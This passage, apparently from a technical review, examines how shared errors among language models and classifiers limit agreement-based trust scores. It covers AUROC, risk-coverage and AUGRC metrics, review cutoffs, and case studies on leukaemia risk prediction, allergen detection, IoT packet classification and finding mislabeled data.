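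Most evidence suggests that better models share a larger proportion of their errors, but it's hard to say how much larger because some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer keys. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite, with a correlation of only .12 between its two best models, Claude and Gemini, and an average of .90 among the eight weaker ones. It is weak evidence against the larger studies, because it covers only 62 tasks and measures how far responses drift, not whether labels are right.

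Models that share a larger proportion of their errors don't necessarily share more errors in total. A model that is wrong on 8% of inputs can share errors with another model on at most 8% of inputs, while two much weaker models may both be wrong on far more.

### What correlations between pairs leave out

The correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. For example, three models that are each wrong half the time could make errors in either of two ways. In the first, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely patterns. In both cases, any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so their errors are uncorrelated. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first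 case and never in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The form of the question also mattered. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, all the models failed on the same 10. With four options, a broad pool of models will usually include one that guesses right. Chen counts an input whenever all the models are wrong, even if their answers differ. A vote share would be low when the wrong answers are scattered, so these figures overstate how often agreement would mislead a user.

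### Is disagreement better evidence than agreement?

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, argue that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models share training data and defaults. They consider disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. In their one example, they were testing models that translate database code and tried a second model to save money. The two models disagreed on one piece of code, which turned out to be a wrong translation that the system had accepted.

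The arithmetic for five models partly supports them. A label that the other four models reject is wrong at least 98% of the time, with or without shared errors. But shared errors reduce the chance that a unanimous label is right from 99.9% to 83.3%, which is close to each model's 80% accuracy over all inputs. Disagreement is also much weaker evidence if the user knows only that the vote was split. With shared errors, any one of the five models is then wrong 25% of the time, compared with 20% over all inputs.

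In Kohli's results on real data, the majority label was right on 72.0% of all items, 90.9% of the unanimous ones and 63.1% of the rest. Compared with the odds for all items, the odds that the label was right were almost four times as high when the vote was unanimous and only a third lower when it was split. Agreement was therefore stronger evidence than disagreement, but far weaker than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. In that case, about 99.98% of unanimous labels would have been right.

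Disagreement is also weak evidence against a model that is more accurate than its checkers, since the checkers' mistakes cause most of the disagreements. The claim by Grynets and colleagues therefore holds best when several models are about equally accurate and most of them reject a label. Agreement can also mislead. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's trivia answers, it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

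### Choosing or training models to differ

Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to get different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Using different families did help in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the mean error correlation among 21 judges was .53 within a model family and .34 across families. That panel was worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but it still beat every individual judge.

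Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only .07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes on the general pairs, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of these pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three most accurate judges. The mixed panel did better on the safety pairs, at 71.3% against 68.0%. These differences are about seven and ten pairs, so neither is conclusive.

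Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models often outvoted a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The gain was smaller on mathematics and could have been due to chance there. Diversity therefore seems to improve accuracy only when the models are about equally good.

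A checker that is too weak to improve the vote might still flag errors, which is what a trust score is for. Hossain and colleagues' averages for the general pairs give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a judge that is right 92% of the time makes 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and a person reviews every decision on which a second judge disagrees.

| Second judge | Error correlation | Decisions to review | Errors found |
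|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate | .56 | 65 | 32 |
| Small open model, 66% accurate | .07 | 348 | 44 |

The small model finds 12 more errors but requires 283 more reviews. A reviewer who used the leading model and then checked 283 of the remaining decisions at random would expect to find about 14 more. Here, the small model's independence doesn't make up for its lower accuracy. It could if the loss of accuracy were smaller, or if missing an error were so serious that the user was willing to review a third of the decisions anyway.

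Developers can also train models to differ, for example by giving each one different training data, but this too can lower accuracy. In the experiment by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, training two networks on different photographs raised their disagreement from 30.7% to 35.4%, with almost no change in accuracy, because every network still learned from 10,000 photographs. A developer with a fixed supply of labelled data would have to divide it, so each network would learn from less. Bagging has a similar drawback.

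Another way is to train models directly to disagree, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did with their check models. This reduced accuracy only slightly on coloured digits, but few users could retrain a large language model this way.

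## Whether ranking by score finds the unreliable predictions

A hospital whose classifier labels 1,000 scans a day may have time to check only 100 of them. It can use any trust score to choose which ones, by sorting the day's predictions by score, sending the lowest 100 to a doctor and accepting the other 900. If the doctor always finds the right label, the only errors left are among the 900. Only the order of the scores matters for this, so they need not be calibrated.

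### Ranking the ten predictions

The ten-prediction example has seven right predictions and three wrong ones, so its AUROC is computed from 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The table shows the number of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

| Wrong prediction | Right predictions above it, by softmax confidence | Right predictions above it, by vote share |
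|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 1.5 |
| I | 6 | 6 |
| Total out of 21 | 11 | 13.5 |
| AUROC | .52 | .64 |

Softmax confidence is barely better than chance here. Vote share does better because it ranks C near the bottom, but it does worse on E, which has five votes and so ties with the correct predictions A, B and F.

Suppose a reviewer can check only three of the ten predictions. The three with the lowest softmax confidence are J, I and H, of which only I is wrong. Five of the seven predictions accepted without review are then right, or 71%, barely more than the 70% for all ten. The three with the lowest vote share are G, C and I, of which C and I are wrong, so six of the seven accepted predictions are right, or 86%.

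The reviewer doesn't reach E when ranking by vote share. With more time, and with ties broken by softmax confidence, the reviewer would reach E eighth. Softmax confidence alone also needs eight reviews to find all three errors, because it ranks C eighth. In this example, vote share finds the second error sooner than softmax confidence does, but it doesn't find the third any sooner.

### Risk-coverage curves

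A team deciding how much to review needs to know the error rate at each level of coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots this. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), which cites El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010) for the curve, calls the error rate among accepted predictions the selective risk:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{number of accepted predictions that are wrong}}{\text{number of accepted predictions}}$$

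The table shows the curves for the ten predictions. The vote share figures are averages over every possible order of the tied predictions.

| Predictions accepted | Selective risk, softmax confidence | Selective risk, vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% |
| 7 | 29% | 14% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 33% | 33% |
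| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 24.9% | 23.9% |

Rejecting more predictions usually lowers the selective risk, but a poor ranking can raise it. When the softmax user goes from accepting seven predictions to accepting five, the risk rises from 29% to 40%, because the two newly rejected predictions, F and G, were both correct.

The area under the curve is the average in the last row, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare alternatives to softmax confidence, and the DEGRE results above use it too. On the ten predictions, the two scores have almost equal areas, although their AUROCs are .52 and .64.

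### A criticism of the area, and a repair

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives far too much weight to errors with high scores. An error near the top of the ranking counts at almost every level of coverage, and it counts most when few predictions are accepted, because selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, an error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error ranked 500th.

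The area can therefore differ greatly between two rankings of the same quality. For example, two classifiers might each make ten predictions and get eight right. If one classifier's errors rank first and last and the other's rank fifth and sixth, both have an AUROC of .5, but the area is .30 for the former and .15 for the latter.

Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers score on CIFAR-10 with the entropy of a network's predictions averaged over dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked predictions better, but the entropy method had the better area under the risk-coverage curve. A handful of confident errors, out of 446, caused this. The photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the classifier may not have been at fault in all of them.

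Their repair is to divide by the number of all predictions instead of the number accepted:

$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{number of accepted predictions that are wrong}}{\text{number of all predictions}}$$

If a system accepts five of ten predictions and two of those are wrong, the selective risk is 40% and the generalised risk is 20%. An error ranked first among 1,000 now adds only about twice as much to the area as one ranked 500th. With $a$ for accuracy, the new area is

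$$(1 - \text{AUROC}) \times a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and scores higher than the right one. Lower is better, and AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. AUROC alone ignores accuracy, so extra errors can raise it if they get low scores.

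For the ten predictions, $a = .7$. The new area is .145 for softmax confidence and .120 for vote share. Random scores would average .150 and a perfect ranking would get .045, so the gap between the two scores is now visible.

Traub and colleagues then reran Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, adding some scores based on temperature scaling. Switching to the new area changed which three of the 13 scores ranked highest on five of the six image datasets. Small differences in the older tables therefore deserve little weight.

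The old area can still be the right choice for a user who will accept only the most trusted tenth of predictions, because errors among the highest-scored predictions matter a lot to that user. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest instead computing the new area over only the relevant range of coverage. They also keep the ordinary selective risk for a system with a fixed cutoff, because a patient can read it as the probability that an accepted diagnosis is wrong.

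### Ties

Many predictions tie on vote share, so a reviewer who strictly follows the vote-share ranking can stop only after one prediction (G), three, four, six or all ten. A reviewer with time for five has to choose between D and H for the fifth, since each has four votes.

Ties also make published results harder to compare. The four unanimous predictions could appear in any order, and a program that keeps the file's order will place E according to its position in the file. The old area for vote share is .35 if E comes first of the four and .16 if it comes last. AUROC avoids this by counting a tie as half.

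Breaking ties by softmax confidence is the simplest remedy, and it raises the AUROC of vote share from .64 to .67 in the example. It helps only when the classifier is less confident in a unanimous error than in a correct unanimous prediction. The classifier's confidence in E is .90, which is lower than in A and B but higher than in F.

### Choosing a cutoff

A team with a fixed amount of time can review predictions starting with the lowest scores and stop when the time runs out. If predictions arrive one at a time and need an immediate decision, the team has to estimate a cutoff from the scores of earlier predictions. This doesn't require true labels, because the team only needs to know how many predictions fall below the cutoff.

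A team that wants to keep errors below some limit needs labels. It can sort a labelled sample by score and accept as many of the highest-scoring predictions as the limit allows. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 accepted examples with no errors, because a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. If it finds any errors, it needs more examples.

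A cutoff based on costs, as in Chow's rule, needs calibrated scores.

The cutoff can also fail when the inputs change. If the cutoff is a fixed score, harder inputs usually send more predictions to review, which at least warns the team. If it selects a fixed share of predictions, the review list stays the same length while more errors pass. Neither helps if the models become wrong but still agree.

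### Infection risk in leukaemia

In *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk*, Agius, Brieghel and colleagues (2020) used agreement among models to choose patients for a drug trial. The patients had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a slow-growing blood cancer. Many people with CLL need no treatment at first, but infections are a common cause of death. The ensemble, called CLL-TIM, predicts whether a patient will have a serious infection or need treatment for the leukaemia within two years. The researchers counted an infection whenever a doctor ordered a blood culture, whatever the result.

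The researchers trained 2,000 models on Danish patient records, varying the algorithm, the settings and the measurements each model used. A search procedure assembled 29 candidate ensembles from these models. The researchers chose one with 28 members, partly because its members differed from one another. Twenty members predict the combined outcome, five predict only treatment and three predict only infection.

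Agius and colleagues describe confidence as the strength of agreement among the 28 models, but they measure it by the average predicted risk. A prediction is "high risk" if the average is above .5, and it has high confidence if the average is above .58 or below .28. They chose these cutoffs using 642 validation patients, so that 20% would be predicted high-risk with high confidence and 30% low-risk with high confidence.

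Averaging the models' risk estimates is different from taking a vote. If 17 of the 28 models gave a patient a risk of .99 and the other 11 gave 0, the average would be .60 and the prediction would have high confidence despite the complete disagreement.

A hazard ratio measures how many times as fast events occur in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. Among 646 test patients, it was 7.3 for the 261 with high-confidence predictions and 2.1 for the other 385. The published 95% interval for the first ratio, 7.2 to 7.5, looks far too narrow for 261 patients, but the difference between the two ratios is large.

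Some of that difference would appear with any informative risk estimate, because the high-confidence group leaves out patients with middling risk and compares those at the two extremes. A single model's risk estimate would probably also give a higher hazard ratio at its extremes. Agius and colleagues did not test one, so the study can't show that 28 models rank patients better than one model's own confidence.

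CLL-TIM's high-confidence predictions had an area under the precision-recall curve of .78. The standard clinical index, CLL-IPI, reached at most .52, even in versions that left out intermediate-risk patients. But CLL-TIM uses far more information about each patient, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether agreement between models identifies reliable predictions.

The error rates are less striking than the hazard ratios. In a subset of 288 test patients with complete follow-up, CLL-TIM labelled 86 as high-risk, and 63% of those had an event within two years. Among the 60 whose predictions had high confidence, 72% had an event. These figures imply that about 11 of the other 26 (42%) did. The ranking therefore separates better predictions from worse ones, but more than a quarter of the confident high-risk labels were wrong.

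The German patients were missing about half of the measurements that the models use. Instead of keeping the Danish cutoffs, Agius and colleagues labelled the top 20% of these patients by predicted risk as high-risk and the bottom 30% as low-risk. Among those labelled high-risk, 44% went two years without an event, compared with 28% of the confidently high-risk Danish patients. The ranking still worked, but a confident label was less reliable. The German group was also healthier at the start, which may account for part of the difference.

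The researchers planned to use the predictions in PreVent-ACaLL, a randomised trial of whether three months of two cancer drugs could prevent infections and delay treatment. Only patients with a confident high-risk prediction would be eligible, to avoid giving the drugs to people who didn't need them. The researchers also planned to follow the untreated patients and those with low-risk or low-confidence predictions, which would test the ranking on new patients. The 2020 paper describes the trial but reports no results from it.

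### Allergens on a production line

Agreement is easier to check in a factory, where someone knows which powder is on the belt. In *Domain Adaptation for In-Line Allergen Classification of Agri-Food Powders Using Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, Bowler, Ozturk and colleagues (2022) used two sensors that measured infrared absorption to classify 19 food powders as gluten, gluten-free, peanut, tree nut or egg. They aimed to catch the wrong ingredient before it reached a product.

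The ensemble consisted of five networks trained from different random weights, using labelled readings from powders at rest and unlabelled readings from moving ones. On 625 test readings from powders moving at the fastest of three speeds, it was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for a single network. The table shows the errors by number of votes.

| Networks giving the label (of 5) | Readings | Wrong | Error rate |
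|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 7 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 561 | 8 | 1.4% |

The error rate falls steeply as agreement rises, and the AUROC is .75. A factory that checked every reading without a unanimous vote would make 64 checks and find 11 of the 19 errors. The other eight are among the 561 readings with unanimous votes. Vote share can't rank these readings because they all have the same score, and checking them at random would take about 70 checks per error found.

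Six of the eight unanimous errors were peanut powders that all five networks labelled as gluten. The ensemble made only seven errors on peanut powders, so vote share would have missed six of them. None of its five errors on coconut flour were unanimous. The average error rate for unanimous labels does not show that most of these errors involve one of the most dangerous allergens.

Bowler and colleagues suggest adding networks, especially for production lines that handle peanuts. This would help if a sixth or seventh network disagreed with the first five, but more networks trained on the same readings may well repeat the error. They also suggest a stricter confidence limit for these lines, but the strictest limit possible with five networks is a unanimous vote.

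The proposed rule for stopping the line is also questionable. Production would stop only if the networks reported a wrong ingredient with confidence above the cutoff. This prevents needless stops, but the line would also keep running after a low-confidence warning about peanuts. A quick manual check of such warnings would be safer.

The researchers did not rank the readings by softmax confidence, although the networks already produce it. Averaging the five networks' probabilities could have shown whether they were less confident in any of the eight unanimous errors than in the 553 correct unanimous labels. The researchers also took ten readings from each powder sample, so the readings are not fully independent, and several errors may come from one sample.

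### Network traffic

Pasquini, Vasa and colleagues had far more data in *Exploring the Reliability of IoT Packet Classifiers*. They identified household devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, from single packets of network traffic, using three classifiers adapted from earlier research. The classifiers used different algorithms and different packet features. The researchers trained them on the first 70% of two weeks of traffic and tested them on the rest.

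The three classifiers were right on 73%, 80% and 81% of test packets. The researchers combined them by using the label that at least two agreed on, or the most confident classifier's label if all three differed. This combination was right on 82% of packets.

| Agreement | Share of packets | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70.6% | 96.8% |
| Two agree | 24.1% | 53.5% |
| None agree | 5.3% | 17.0% |

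The AUROC, calculated from the figures in the table, is about .87. Rejecting every packet without a unanimous label removes 29% of packets and about seven-eighths of the errors. It also removes many correct labels, since more than half of the labels with two votes were correct.

The classifiers shared errors despite their different designs. All three gave the same wrong label on 2.3% of packets. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 1%.

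Overall, 96.8% of unanimous labels were right, but the share varied a good deal by device. For several devices, every unanimous label was right, while for one speaker only 65% were. For a set of smart scales, the order was reversed, with 53% of unanimous labels right, against 84% of those with two votes and 93% of those on which all three models differed. The scales sent only 917 test packets, so they had little effect on the average. A user who cares about one device would need to check the ranking for that device.

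One camera, the Nest Dropcam, appeared only in the test data, so every label it got was wrong. All three classifiers disagreed on 94% of its packets. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a run of complete disagreement could reveal a new device on a network. This camera accounts for more than half of all packets with complete disagreement. Without it, about 40% of the labels given under complete disagreement would have been right, instead of 17%.

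The classifiers agreed on only a few Nest Dropcam packets, and on those they all gave the same wrong label, Dropcam, which is a similar camera. Their confidence in that label ranged from 50% to 100%. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that confidence need not match reliability, but agreement was also misleading on these packets.

They did not compare the rankings by trust score and by softmax confidence over the whole test set. A fair comparison would accept the 70.6% of packets with the highest softmax confidence and check whether more or fewer than 96.8% were classified correctly. Discarding doubtful packets raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, but any useful score would raise it by some amount.

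### Finding wrong labels in datasets

A wrong label in the training data can make a whole ensemble agree on a mistake. Bowler and colleagues, for example, put buckwheat flour in the gluten group. Buckwheat naturally contains no gluten, though milling can contaminate it. If that label was wrong, all five networks learned the same mistake, and it counted as correct in the test.

The same kind of ranking can help find wrong labels in a dataset. The score is then for the recorded label instead of the one a classifier predicts. A person checks the lowest-scoring examples and corrects any wrong labels.

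Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, tested several scores for finding label errors in photographs. One score was the probability that a network gives to the recorded label. Another was softmax confidence, which ignores the recorded label. They scored each photograph with a network that had not trained on it. Both work at Cleanlab, which publishes software for finding label errors.

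If a clear picture of a cat has the recorded label "dog" and the network gives "cat" .97 and "dog" .02, the softmax confidence is .97, which doesn't flag the picture as a problem. The probability of the recorded label is .02, which puts the picture near the top of the review list.

They measured lift, which is the rate of wrong labels among the reviewed examples divided by the rate in the whole dataset. A lift of 1 is no better than checking examples at random. The table gives the lift for their most accurate network, first when reviewing 100 examples and then when reviewing as many examples as there are wrong labels.

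| Dataset | Recorded label's probability, 100 reviews | Softmax confidence, 100 reviews | Recorded label's probability, longer review | Softmax confidence, longer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 4.99 | 5.32 | 3.80 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, many human errors | 2.49 | 2.06 | 2.36 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, fewer human errors | 11.10 | 4.99 | 10.34 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial errors | 5.01 | .30 | 4.94 | .61 |

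Ranking by the recorded label's probability works much better than ranking by softmax confidence on most of these datasets. On artificial errors, softmax confidence is worse than random checking because the pictures with changed labels are mostly clear. On the food photographs, softmax confidence is slightly better than the recorded label's probability for the first 100 reviews but clearly worse for the longer list. Kuan and Mueller care most about the top of the list, since checking even 1% of a million examples takes 10,000 reviews.

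On the three CIFAR-10 datasets, five scores that use the recorded label had the same lift across 100 reviews. All five had probably reached the maximum, meaning that all 100 reviewed labels were wrong. A short review list can therefore be too easy a test to tell good scores apart.

Kuan and Mueller also combined five networks, so the result can be compared directly with a single network's probability. An equal average was sometimes the best method, but on many datasets it did worse than the best single network. Giving more weight to networks that predicted the recorded labels well worked best overall. It never did significantly worse than the best single network, and it did much better on a dataset of handwritten Roman numerals.

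George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) ran a larger benchmark in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* and trained about three million models on 19 datasets of text and tables. Most of the wrong labels came from imperfect automatic rules, such as labelling a message by the words it contains. In separate tests, the researchers gave 30% of examples a random label.

In one benchmark, the 10% of examples that each method scored as least trustworthy were given their true labels, and a classifier was trained on the corrected data. On most datasets, this classifier did better than one trained after correcting a random 10%, but no method was clearly best. One method, small loss, uses only the probability that a model gives to the recorded label, so it is closely related to softmax confidence. The most consistent method, AGRA, checks whether an example would change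 the model in the same direction as other examples do, which is a form of agreement between examples.

George and colleagues also tried deleting the least trusted examples without any human review. This usually helped if they had a separate set of correctly labelled examples for choosing the cutoff and other settings. When that set contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, deletion did not help, and it often appeared best to delete nothing. They point out that anyone who has correctly labelled examples might do better to train on them directly.

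How well a score found random errors did not predict how well it found errors made by the automatic rules. Rules make systematic mistakes, and a model can learn these as if they were real patterns. This limits what experiments with randomly changed labels, such as those by Stern and colleagues, can show about real data.

A higher AUROC for finding wrong labels was only weakly correlated with a better final classifier. One reason may be that the methods tended to flag examples from rare classes, which are harder to learn and so look mislabeled. A human reviewer can keep the label on such an example, but an automatic filter deletes the example, leaving the classifier with even fewer examples of the rare class to learn from.
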